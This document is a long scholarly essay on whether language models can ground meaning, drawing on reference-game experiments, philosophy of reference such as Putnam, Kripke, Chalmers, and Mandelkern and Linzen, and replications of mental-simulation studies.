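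### Ice skaters, overhearers and Lego

Much of the evidence comes from reference games, in which a director describes one item among several and a matcher must pick it out. In the best-known version, from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), eight pairs of Stanford students played with a screen between partners. Each student had the same 12 cards, showing abstract figures made from tangram puzzle pieces. The director's cards were in a target order, and the matcher had to put the other set in the same order. The partners could talk as much as they liked, and they played six rounds with a new order each time.

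One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". Descriptions also got shorter on average.

| Per figure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Words the director used | 41 | 8 |
| Turns the director took | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Settled by one simple description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
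| Matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

The pairs placed only 2% of the figures wrongly, so the shorter descriptions didn't come at the cost of accuracy.

The shrinking choice of cards does not fully explain why descriptions got shorter. In the first round, the director used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive card. In the sixth round, the number of remaining cards fell just as fast, but the director used only 0.4 fewer words per card. By then the pair had a name for each figure and no longer needed to distinguish it from the others. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

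Seeing the figures wasn't enough to settle how these students would describe them. Nothing in the shape makes it an ice skater rather than a ballet dancer, so the pair had to agree on that between them. The experiment doesn't show that conversation can replace sight, because all the students could see the figures.

In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark tested whether a listener has to take part in a conversation to understand it or only has to hear everything. They added a silent third person to the game, who had the same figures and tried to arrange them by listening to the director, either on tape or in the same room. These overhearers heard the same words as the matchers but made more mistakes. A matcher can interrupt the director to ask "Putting a shoe on?", but an overhearer gets that kind of help only if the matcher is confused about the same things.

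This result is limited evidence against text-only models, although such a model is an overhearer to every conversation in its training data. An overhearer in the experiment listened to one conversation, while a model is trained on millions, which may include many cases where the same confusion is resolved. Once people are talking to it, the model is also a participant and can produce clarifying questions.

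Clark and Krych's experiment comes closest to separating the value of seeing from the value of talking. A director had a model made of six to eight large Lego blocks and instructed a builder, who had to copy it from loose blocks. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks, and in another 14, a low barrier hid them. In ten more pairs, the director recorded the instructions alone, and the builder worked from the tape later, pausing and rewinding at will. Each pair built ten models.

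| | Talking, blocks visible | Talking, blocks hidden | Recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds |
| Words per model, both partners | 213 | 450 | not reported |
| Models with a mistake | 4% | 5% | 39% |

When the director could see the blocks, the builder often didn't need to speak. One director said "Take a short blue", saw her partner pick one up, and went straight on to say where it should go. Pairs with a barrier had to do this checking aloud. On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, checking took 21% of the time with the barrier and 5% without it. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference. Gergle (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, describes how research on remote work similarly shifted its focus from views of faces to views of the work area, though studies that used video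 to share the work area had mixed results.

Seeing the blocks halved the time but barely affected accuracy, while being able to talk cut the share of faulty models to about an eighth. The recorded instructions seem to have caused most of the errors, because when Clark and Krych gave the worst set to a second builder, he got nine of the ten models wrong, and the first builder had got all ten wrong. For this task, the shared-scene claim therefore holds only in a weaker form: partners don't both have to see the work, but seeing it saves a lot of effort. However, the builders could see their own blocks and describe them. A system with no view of the work would depend entirely on its partner for that description, and would need to know what to ask.

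### Do people really keep track of each other?

The psychologist Boaz Keysar, a persistent critic of the theory, argues in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) that many experiments can't show whether people used information because they shared it or simply because they had it. A director who says "the ice skater" in round six may be thinking of the matcher, or may just be repeating what worked. A fair test has to keep the information the same and change only whether the partners share it.

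Keysar, Barr, Balin and Brauner ran such a test in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000). A director and a listener sat on opposite sides of a set of pigeonholes, some of which had backs, so that only the listener could see inside. There might be three candles, with the smallest hidden from the director. When the director asked for the small candle, the listener should have taken the smaller of the two that both people could see. Eye tracking showed that listeners often looked first at the hidden candle, and some reached for it, although they knew the director couldn't mean it. Keysar and his colleagues concluded that people start from their own point of view and use common ground only to correct their first interpretation.

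One reply is that the hidden candle was the smallest of the three, so "the small candle" described it better than it described the right one. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) used objects that fitted the description equally well, and found that listeners favoured the shared one from the earliest moments, though the hidden one still distracted them. Brown-Schmidt, Gunlogson and Tanenhaus (2008) studied questions, where common ground should have the opposite effect because people mostly ask about what they can't see. Their listeners distinguished shared from private information. These results suggest that people use common ground early but not reliably, as one influence among several.

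Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod offered a more radical alternative in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (2004). They argued that partners come to understand each other mainly by automatic imitation. Hearing a word or sentence pattern makes a person more likely to use it, and two people who talk in the same way tend to come to think about the situation in the same way. On this account, partners rarely need to work out what the other knows unless something has gone wrong.

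The shrinking tangram descriptions fit both theories. As Galati and Brennan (2010) point out, repetition makes a phrase easier for the speaker to produce and lets the listener manage with weaker cues, so a shorter phrase suits both. Changing partners distinguishes the theories, because the speaker's habits stay the same while the common ground disappears. Brennan and Clark (1996) found that directors who had been using a specific name, such as "the loafer", often kept using it with the same partner even when only one shoe was left and "the shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "the shoe". Brennan and Clark called these temporary agreements on how to describe something conceptual pacts. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) likewise concluded that people prefer evidence from conversation when judging what they share with a partner.

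Listeners also seem to notice pacts, at least when someone breaks one. Metzing and Brennan (2003) found that listeners were slower to find a familiar object when their old partner gave it a new name than when a newcomer used the same new name. But Barr and Keysar (2002) found that listeners followed an established name as quickly from a newcomer as from their old partner. That result is weaker evidence against pacts than it seems, because a familiar name is easy to follow whoever says it.

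The critics have a good case against the idea that people constantly consult a detailed record of what their partner knows, but they haven't shown that common ground plays no role. All of these accounts also depend on repair, since people who start from their own viewpoint or imitate each other will sometimes misunderstand each other and have to correct the mistake. To converse as people do, dialogue systems therefore need to notice and fix misunderstandings, but they don't need endless layers of beliefs about beliefs.

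### Borrowing the meaning of "elm"

In *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006) used these ideas to challenge Harnad's followers directly. They argue that linking words to perception is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to mean what it says.

Their argument starts from an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, and some have never seen an elm. When such a person asks "Is that an elm?", they are still asking about elms. They have borrowed the word's meaning from other speakers, who may have borrowed it themselves, in a chain that leads back to someone who knows elms by sight. If people can mean elm without being able to recognize one, it would be unfair to deny that a machine can mean elm just because it can't recognize one either.

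DeVault and colleagues built a program, COREF, that worked with a user to identify shapes on a screen. COREF counted a rectangle as a square if its sides were nearly equal, and it called a slightly oblong one "a square". The user replied that there was no square, but COREF ignored this and kept referring to "the square". DeVault and colleagues argue that COREF failed to mean square by "square" because it ignored the correction, and that the inaccurate rule alone would have been forgivable.

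They call their requirement societal grounding, and it sets two conditions for a speaker who uses a word such as "elm". The speaker's internal symbol must have got its meaning either from the speaker's own perception of elms or from someone else who meant elm by the word. The speaker must also stay committed to that meaning, by treating what others say and what the speaker perceives as evidence about what elms are, and revising their beliefs to fit. In an improved dialogue, which they sketched but had not yet built, COREF asks "isn't the solid one a square?", is told no, and adjusts its margin for error.

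The argument works well against the demand that each speaker must have perceived whatever they talk about, but it is weaker as an argument that language can do without perception. The chain for "elm" still ends with someone who has seen elms, so the community needs the senses even if not every member does. And Putnam's speaker, who can't identify an elm, has seen plenty of other trees. DeVault and colleagues claim only that a system could have "little perceptual experience". Borrowing one word also differs from borrowing all of them at once, which was Harnad's point in the harder version of his dictionary example, where the learner has no first language to start from.

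Their demand for commitment also applies to systems with good visual input. A chatbot that accepts a correction about squares but loses it when the conversation ends was committed to the meaning only for that conversation.

### Mistakes as the test

Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, adopt this view and make repair central to it. They argue that systems show whether they can ground meaning when a conversation breaks down, and that training on large amounts of successful dialogue is unlikely to teach this. As evidence, they note that a one-year-old who asks for a doll and is misunderstood will often repeat "doll!" even if the adult has meanwhile handed it over with all the other toys. The child seems to want to be understood as well as to get the doll.

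The systems Benotti and Blackburn tried are now obsolete, but one failure is still instructive. A text adventure game that ran on GPT-2 said that a purse held seven coins, then eighty-one, and changed the subject when asked which was right. GPT-2 was trained mostly on web pages, whereas BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, was trained on online conversations full of corrections and apologies. When told that "Blender" didn't mean the 3D software, BlenderBot replied "Oh, I see", but two turns later it said that it liked to use the Blender chatbot to make 3D models. It had learned the form of a repair, but the correction didn't change what it went on to say. A good test for any newer system is whether its next action changes after a correction, regardless of whether it apologizes.

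Benotti and Blackburn also object to the order of the World Scopes, which puts social life last. Schlangen (2023), in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do*, calls that order "curiously backwards" as a description of people, who get to know other minds long before they encounter written text. Children do learn about other minds first, but that doesn't show that every learner must.

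Schlangen describes the partners in a face-to-face conversation as free, independent and similar. Neither can force the other to understand, because they are free, and they know different things, because they are independent. They are similar enough to guess what they share, but they have to check the guess. That checking is conversational grounding, which Schlangen lists separately from linking words and gestures to the things around the agent.

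Researchers can easily add pictures to a task without making it a real conversation. In one popular test, visual dialogue, a system answers a series of questions about an image. Schlangen objects that one side only asks and the other only answers, so the system never has to consider what its partner knows or establish that they have understood each other. A high score is evidence that the system can interpret images and follow a sequence of questions, but hardly any evidence that it can build common ground.

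Benotti, Blackburn and Schlangen make a strong case that a system needs these abilities when it talks to people. Their arguments don't establish the further participation claim, that it must acquire them by acting and talking with partners during training. A model might learn from transcripts when to ask "The blue one?". BlenderBot's empty "Oh, I see" is a reason to doubt this, but BlenderBot was one small system, and a larger or differently trained one might do better.

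### Sharing a room without sharing a view

Chai, She and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, tested what happens when partners are in the same place but perceive it differently. A person and a small humanoid robot faced a table with ten everyday objects, and the person had to teach the robot secret names for six of them, such as Eric for the orange bottle. The researchers made the robot fail to recognise 10% or 30% of the objects in the easier conditions and 60% or 90% in the harder ones. They also varied its replies. One version of the robot pointed and said something brief like "Got it", while the other pointed and also said what it took the object to be, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". Each of 24 people held four conversations.

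| Objects the robot recognised | Robot's replies | Person believed all the names had got across | Names right in those conversations, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Brief | 17 of 24 | 3.5 |
| Most | Talkative | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |
| Few | Brief | 14 of 24 | 2.4 |
| Few | Talkative | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |

People were far more likely to think they had succeeded with the brief robot, but they were usually wrong. When it recognised few objects, it had learned fewer than half of the names on average in the conversations its partners considered complete. People could hear the talkative robot's errors, so they were slower to believe it had understood.

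The difference in correct names fell just short of statistical significance. Chai and colleagues then repeated the 53 unfinished conversations with a person correcting the robot's language processing. Among the conversations that people now considered complete, the talkative robot got 4.5 names right and the brief one 3.3 when the robots recognised few objects. When they recognised most objects, talking more made little difference. These averages come from only 28 conversations, but they fit the theory's prediction that describing what one sees should matter most when the partner sees something else.

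Only 12 of the talkative robot's 48 original conversations reached a point where the person was satisfied, compared with 31 for the brief robot. This was partly because the talkative robot mentioned new objects, which made the conversation harder for its own software to follow. Better language processing should fix that problem.

By ordinary standards the person and the robot were physically co-present, since they stood at the same table and the robot pointed at things. But people took the robot's "Got it" as they would from another person, who could see the bottle as well as they could. It meant only that the robot's confidence in its guess had reached 80%. A better camera would make more of the guesses right, but people would still need a way to tell when a guess was wrong.

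## The case that text can be enough

Unlike the robot at the table, a text-only model has no camera, yet several philosophers and computer scientists believe that one could mean things by its words, or perhaps even think. In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that it wasn't obvious such models could ever understand language, but that they knew of no definitive reason why not.

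Other writers have offered positive arguments, but for different conclusions. Some concern whether a word can get its meaning from other words, some concern whether a machine's words can refer to anything, and one concerns whether a being without senses could think at all.

### Meaning from other words

A child can learn what "bachelor" means without meeting a bachelor, from an adult who says that bachelors are unmarried men. According to the theory of conceptual role, much of meaning works like this, because a concept's content lies largely in its relations to other concepts. On this view, having the concept of a mug mostly means drawing the right conclusions about mugs, such as that they hold liquid, are smaller than buckets and may break if dropped. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). As Chalmers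 describes their view, conceptual role is an alternative to reference in explaining what a model's words mean.

Text clearly carries many of the connections between words. A model that has to predict what follows "She dropped the mug and it" will do better if its training has linked dropping with breaking. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's vectors can capture loose, informal connections that a formal analysis of definitions might miss. If meaning consists mostly of connections like these, then Harnad's learner, who could only follow a Chinese dictionary from one definition to another, was learning the right kind of thing. The trouble was that a dictionary records so few of the connections.

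However, a network of words can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in everything ever written. We would then read that most people are left-handed and that the heart is on the right, and every inference from one sentence to another would still work. So a learner who knew only the connections between words couldn't tell which word belongs to which side. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks are equally coherent, and that something outside the network has to explain why ours fits our world. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose role in reasoning may be all the meaning they have.

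Chalmers thinks people's concepts have one layer of content that comes largely from experience, as with colour and space, and another that comes largely from conceptual role, the part a concept plays in reasoning, as with logic, number and cause. Text could supply the second layer. A text-only model might then grasp "mortgage" much better than "red", with "mug" somewhere in between.

### Luke and Peano

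Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's connection to the world can come from its history. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class and texts the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the result.

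Yet Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He once read a single sentence about him, and it contained the same mistake, so his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. If a speaker's beliefs determined what a name refers to, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so something other than his beliefs must determine what the name refers to.

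The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that names pass from speaker to speaker, as "elm" does, and refer to whatever somebody first gave the name to. Mandelkern and Linzen call this initial naming an idealisation, since the origins of words are often messy.

Hilary Putnam, who came up with the elm example, also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, the two populations believe the same things about "water" and draw the same conclusions from it. Still, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has been using it for. This is a problem for conceptual role as a complete theory of meaning, since the same word can refer to different things even when the networks of concepts match.

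Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model trained only on text might still refer to things in the world. To the objection that no string of symbols determines by itself what it refers to, they reply that people wrote the strings in the training data, and that people's use of a name such as "Peano" goes back to Peano himself. This history exists whether or not the model can detect it. A person who reads the name in a sentence can't detect it either, but can still use the name to refer to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence might do so too, provided that it belongs to a linguistic community that uses the name.

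Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to our linguistic community. Membership may require drawing the usual inferences, which are what models learn best from text. It may also require an intention to use words as the community does. This intention can't be an explicit thought, or small children would never refer to anything, but perhaps speakers need an implicit one. Mandelkern and Linzen think it is hard to say whether models have it. Others who share their approach disagree with one another. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Patrick Butlin thinks chatbots refer but plain language models don't, while Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that models' words refer even though the models are not members of our community.

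Unlike a text-only model, Luke has plenty of experience to draw on. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He eventually writes things like "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that Izzy refers to Peano. They are probably right, but Izzy has a human brain, and readers may credit him with a mind before he writes anything. The example makes it plausible that isolation alone wouldn't prevent reference, but a model may lack something else that Izzy has.

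If the argument succeeds, it would also leave open whether a model itself refers to anything, because it would show only that the model's words do. Mandelkern and Linzen separate these two questions and address only the one about words. Similarly, the word "Peano" on a photocopy refers to Peano, even though the photocopier isn't referring to him. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces a related distinction, between a word's conventional meaning and what a speaker means by it, to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. A chain of use can give "mug" its conventional meaning without settling what someone means by "the other one".

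### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers defends a bolder claim about thought itself. He opposes the following argument:

  1. Language models lack senses.

  2. Genuine thought requires senses.

  3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers thinks one could dispute the claim that models lack senses, since text is a kind of input, but he mainly argues against the claim that thought requires senses. To refute it, he needs only one possible thinker that has never sensed anything. The philosopher Avicenna came close to describing one in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created fully formed and floating in space, who sees nothing and can't feel his own limbs but still knows that he exists. Chalmers points out that this man has senses but isn't using them. So he imagines a being with no senses or mental images, which he calls a pure thinker. It might begin with arithmetic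 and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses, and that what we can conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference. The most important kind of defeater would be a discovery about what thinking is. Chemists found that water is H₂O, which rules out water made of anything else, even if we can imagine it. Thinking may likewise turn out to involve an underlying process that requires senses. A pure thinker would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the difference would matter much.

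Chalmers considers five theories that might rule out a pure thinker. One, which Barsalou holds about people, is that all concepts consist partly of sensory traces. According to the others, all thought depends partly on the thinker's relations to its environment, on its tools, on its body or on its movements. A theory has to cover every thought to rule out a pure thinker, and Chalmers finds each of these plausible only for some thoughts. The concept "red" may well consist partly of sensory traces, for instance, but "two" probably doesn't. Even if Barsalou is right about every human concept, machines might be different, and Chalmers notes that Barsalou himself has allowed for this.

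Chalmers concedes that a person born with no working senses, not even bodily ones, would very likely never learn to think. Helen Keller, who is sometimes mentioned in this debate, was not such a person, because she could touch, taste and smell. He also thinks that a pure thinker, which has no senses, couldn't fully grasp redness, riding a bicycle, or the words "painful" and "loud". It could describe space mathematically but would probably lack the idea of space that comes from perceiving it. It couldn't think of an object in front of it as "this", and it arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect it to him.

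Text would remove the obstacle in Obama's case, because a being that reads "Obama is from Hawaii" and many sentences like it joins a chain of use that leads back to him. The word "red" is still a problem. Chalmers compares this being to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. She can talk knowledgeably about red, but she gains a new concept when she leaves the room and sees it.

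If the argument works, it refutes the necessity claim, but it tells us little about machines, because a pure thinker needn't resemble anything we could build. The thinker is also assumed to have concepts already, whereas Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning in the first place. Chalmers says he hasn't argued that language models think, only that lacking senses wouldn't prevent them from thinking.

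Chalmers also points out that a multimodal model receives a picture as a sequence of numbers, and so does a text-only model if someone writes out the same file as text. The two may process it in much the same way, so it would be strange if only one gained a sensory concept of red. He tentatively favors the view that a text-only model could have sensory concepts too, at least while it is processing such a file. If he is right, the line between text-only and multimodal models matters less than most people in this debate assume.

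### What a model's vectors are about

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states and words can refer to anything. They call this the vector grounding problem because today's models compute with vectors, whereas Harnad worried about symbols. They distinguish five kinds of grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | "Mug" and actual mugs |
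| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Mug" and a memory of how mugs look and feel |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Mug", "cup" and "handle" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' ways of using a word | Agreeing that a tankard counts as a mug |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Mug" and its entry in a shop's database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves the problem it names. Every other kind connects one representation to another, which doesn't explain how either comes to be about anything. This is true even of grounding in the senses. If the word "mug" is connected to a stored image, something still has to make that image an image of a mug.

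Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a program to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The program would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But like a language model, it would learn only from records of other beings' interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it would have far more information about the world than a language model, but that the two would differ in degree.

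Their own account of reference comes from theories of how brain states represent things. To represent something, a state must carry information about it. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, so the system must also have acquired or kept the state because the information was useful. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them for doing so. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and firing when there is no edge is an error.

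A language model gets its information about the world through people, whose experiences affect what they write. This connection is indirect, but no more so than most people's connection to enriched uranium. The requirement about usefulness is harder to meet, because success at predicting the next word depends on the text and not on the objects it describes. To meet it, Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to the further training that makes a language model into a chatbot. In a common version, people rank the model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the chatbot to score well on that model. Whether an answer is true depends on the world. So if an internal state survives this training because it helps to produce true answers, it has acquired the function of carrying information about the world.

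In a 2026 summary of the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, and these states affect which moves they predict.

The argument from further training depends heavily on the people who rank the model's outputs. They have senses, and they supply the standard of truth that predicting text doesn't. The argument therefore strictly applies to models trained on text and human judgements, and the case for a model trained on text alone rests on the more tentative argument from prediction. This lends some support to the participation claim, since people here correct the model rather than give it images.

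Raters can't check everything, so the training rewards answers that seem true to them. A state that survives for that reason might have the function of tracking what people find convincing rather than what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière can fairly reply that a state may perform its function badly, but that doesn't settle which function the training gave it.

On their account, adding images doesn't guarantee reference, because a model also needs a history in which it was useful to track mugs, not just patterns of pixels. They find recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics more interesting, because developers train them on perception, action and success together. They also suggest that a model's states might represent features of the world that don't match human concepts at all.

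### What a learner can recover from assertions

These arguments leave it vague how much a learner could get from text. The proof by Merrill and colleagues is more exact. Their learner can ask as often as it likes whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is a generous stand-in for reading unlimited text, on the assumption that people mostly assert what is true. From the answers, the learner must build a representation of each expression that will always reveal whether it matches another:

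⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of the expression e in the context κ, μ(e) is the learner's representation of e, and δ is a procedure that compares two representations without making any more queries.

In a language of simple sums, where context makes no difference, the learner can do this. Given "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals 2+6. The first match is "8", so it stores "2+6" under "8". It later stores "4+4" there too, so it can identify the two as equal without knowing anything about addition. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the original expression.

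Merrill and colleagues show how context can make the learner fail, using a family of simple programming languages. Each language has its own hidden limit, which may be infinite. Every program contains a number and the expression "this number is below the limit". The learner has to work out when that expression has the same value as "true". It might ask about 3, 40 and 1,000, for example.

| Number in the program | Infinite limit | Limit of 1,001 |
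|---|---|---|
| 3 | same as "true" | same as "true" |
| 40 | same as "true" | same as "true" |
| 1,000 | same as "true" | same as "true" |
| 1,001 (not asked) | same as "true" | different |

The answers so far fit both languages, so the learner builds the same representations for both and gets one of them wrong. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the limit could always be one more than the largest number the learner has asked about. No algorithm can avoid this error, although anyone who knew the limit could easily work out every program.

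The result is less damaging to text-only models than it sounds. It counts a learner as a failure for any mistake, even if the learner goes wrong only with numbers above a billion. Senses wouldn't solve the problem, because a learner that watched the programs run would still see only a finite number of runs, and any finite number fits both languages. The obvious remedy is to tell the learner the limit, which somebody could do in written English.

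Other simplifications favour the model. The framework assumes that an expression's value depends only on the words around it, so it doesn't cover a word like "that", whose value may depend on what is in the room. Merrill and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that such words would make the task harder or even impossible. The positive result is also limited, because the learner finds out which expressions have the same value but not what that value is. It would group the sums in the same way if the numerals stood for mugs in a cupboard. Conceptual role left the same gap. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system can't understand meaning if meaning is a matter of identifying things in the world.

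### Whether borrowed meaning counts

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models bypass the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting the connections people have already made between words and the world. They compare two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. In one, the person consults reliable written material and interprets it. In the other, the person prompts a model and interprets the string it produces. People can also learn from experience, which models can't do.

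An answer is sound, in their terms, if every claim that a person would take from it is one that an ideally informed reader could have taken from the written material:

P_AI ⊆ P_human

Anything outside that set is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. Ambiguous prompts make soundness harder to guarantee. Suppose a Londoner and a New Yorker both ask a chatbot how to get to the first floor, which is one flight up in Britain and usually at street level in America. To be safe, the model may say only the little that is correct for both of them, whereas a person would ask which country they were in.

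This is a useful definition of reliability, but the diagram alone can't show that a model's words have no meaning of their own. Floridi and colleagues define the step from output to claim as the user's interpretation, so their framework allows no other source of meaning at that step.

Both sides agree that meaning entered the text through people, but they disagree about whether that meaning can also be the model's own. Luke borrowed his reference to Peano from other speakers, and nobody denies that it is his. Harnad replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière's *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down", and that each speaker must first learn some words through the senses. He argues that blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they can relate what they hear to their own experience. He thinks that a robot able to recognise and handle things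 might have grounding, but that ChatGPT can't while it only processes words.

A defender of inherited reference can answer that the chain isn't entirely indirect, because it ends with people who have seen mugs. Harnad requires it to end in the learner's own experience, because otherwise, he says, the words mean something to us but nothing to the machine. This requirement has some force as a condition on understanding. Luke refers to Peano but hardly understands who he was, and a speaker who knew that little about everything they referred to would understand very little. The requirement is less convincing as a condition on reference, since Kripke's and Putnam's examples suggest that speakers can refer to things they know very little about.

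Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, challenges how Coelho Mollo and Millière use selection. The theory they rely on gained credibility when applied to animals, whose internal states evolved for things like feeding and fleeing. Developers select a chatbot's states for adequate language, and its connection to the world comes from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from biological cases because they depend completely on people. But dependence on a trainer doesn't by itself rule out reference. A trainer decides which of a sniffer dog's alerts earn a treat, and the alerts are still about explosives, although the dog, unlike a chatbot, can smell the explosives.

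A text-only dialogue system can refer to mugs in general, and to a particular mug that someone has described, but if somebody moves that mug, the system cannot detect the change until a person mentions it. It can therefore learn from correction but not from perception, and DeVault and colleagues require speakers to learn from both.

### Looking inside the models

A chain of use also doesn't explain how a model behaves. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models may have a derivative kind of reference, carried by language, but points out that a chain of use leading back to a city doesn't explain how a model tells Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, in conversation. To explain that, researchers have to study how training has organised the connections between words inside the model.

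Mandelkern and Linzen list Ellie Pavlick, who argued the "no" side in New York, among those who think inherited reference might apply to language models. Her experiments with Roma Patel test the more specific question of whether text can teach a model how colours or directions relate to one another. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe them, Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples that linked words to positions on a grid or to colour codes, then checked whether the models could work out other words. The largest model often could, which suggests that text can teach these relations.

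Such a match isn't enough for reference, because some mapping exists between almost any two sets of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also ask whether training selected the model's states for the information they carry, and whether those states guide what the model does. Researchers can test the second by changing a state and seeing whether the output changes to fit. Cojocariu argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This objection is stronger against written exams than against experiments that alter a model's internal states.

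Such experiments could show whether a model has learned the relations that conceptual role requires, and could help show which of its states track the world. But they couldn't decide whether Mandelkern and Linzen are right about reference. Chalmers imagines two physically identical readers of text, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. If inherited reference is real, "water" refers to H₂O for one and to XYZ for the other, and nobody could discover the difference by looking inside them.

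## How far human understanding depends on the senses

Critics of text-only models often assume that people need perception and action to understand language. Psychologists have been testing that assumption for more than twenty years.

According to Barsalou's theory, understanding a word means partly re-running past experience, a process psychologists call mental simulation. On the older view, people understand words through abstract concepts, which are linked to the senses but don't consist of sensory traces. Barsalou's theory is precise enough to test, and the two views lead to different expectations.

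| Test | If understanding is simulation | If understanding uses abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Have people look at a picture or make a movement after a sentence | They respond faster when it fits the sentence, even in ways the sentence leaves unstated | There need be no difference, though one could arise as a side effect |
| Damage or stimulate a brain area that controls movement | Understanding of action words changes | Understanding stays much the same |
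| Question people who have always lacked a sense | Their concepts of what it detects are missing or very different | They can learn most of these concepts in other ways |

### Pencils, eagles and steaks

A thought experiment by Barsalou compares a pencil in a cup, which stands upright, with one in a drawer, which lies flat. Readers should register this difference if they mentally simulate the scene, but might not if they note only that the pencil is inside something.

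*Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012) describes an experiment that Rob Stanfield and Zwaan published in 2001. People read a sentence that implied an object's position, then saw a drawing and had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the object shown. They answered 44 milliseconds faster when the drawing matched the implied position, even though position was irrelevant to the answer. In 2002, Zwaan and other colleagues found a similar advantage for shape. People responded faster to an eagle with its wings spread after reading "The eagle was in the sky", and to one with its wings folded after reading "The eagle was in the nest".

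Colour seemed to work the other way round. In a study by the psychologist Connell, people who had read that John looked at a steak in the butcher's window responded more slowly to a red steak than to a brown one. Zwaan and Pecher repeated all three experiments online, twice each, with much larger samples.

| Implied feature | Original advantage for matching pictures | Two replications |
|---|---|---|
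| Orientation | 44 ms (40 people, d = 0.13) | 33 ms (164 people, d = 0.10); 38 ms (172 people, d = 0.09) |
| Shape | 64 ms (42 people, d = 0.31) | 57 ms (176 people, d = 0.15); 70 ms (176 people, d = 0.18) |
| Colour | −154 ms (42 people, d = −0.27); −138 ms (60 people, d = −0.25) | 157 ms (152 people, d = 0.24); 85 ms (152 people, d = 0.17) |

d is the difference divided by the spread of the response times, and researchers conventionally regard 0.2 as small. The orientation and shape effects were in the same direction as before, but the colour effect reversed. Connell had taken slower responses to matching colours as support for simulation, and Zwaan and Pecher took faster responses the same way. A theory compatible with both results gets little support from either. More recent work favours the faster responses. In the older experiments, whether a picture matched the sentence was correlated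 with the right answer, so people could have used the match as a clue. In *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers*, van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024) removed the correlation and still found a clear advantage for matching colours.

The shape effect has held up in several studies, but the orientation effect, which Barsalou's own example inspired, has failed its largest test. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) tested nearly 4,000 people, using an analysis registered in advance, and found no compelling evidence that people respond faster to a matching orientation. People's scores on a test of mentally rotating objects also did not predict who would show the effect.

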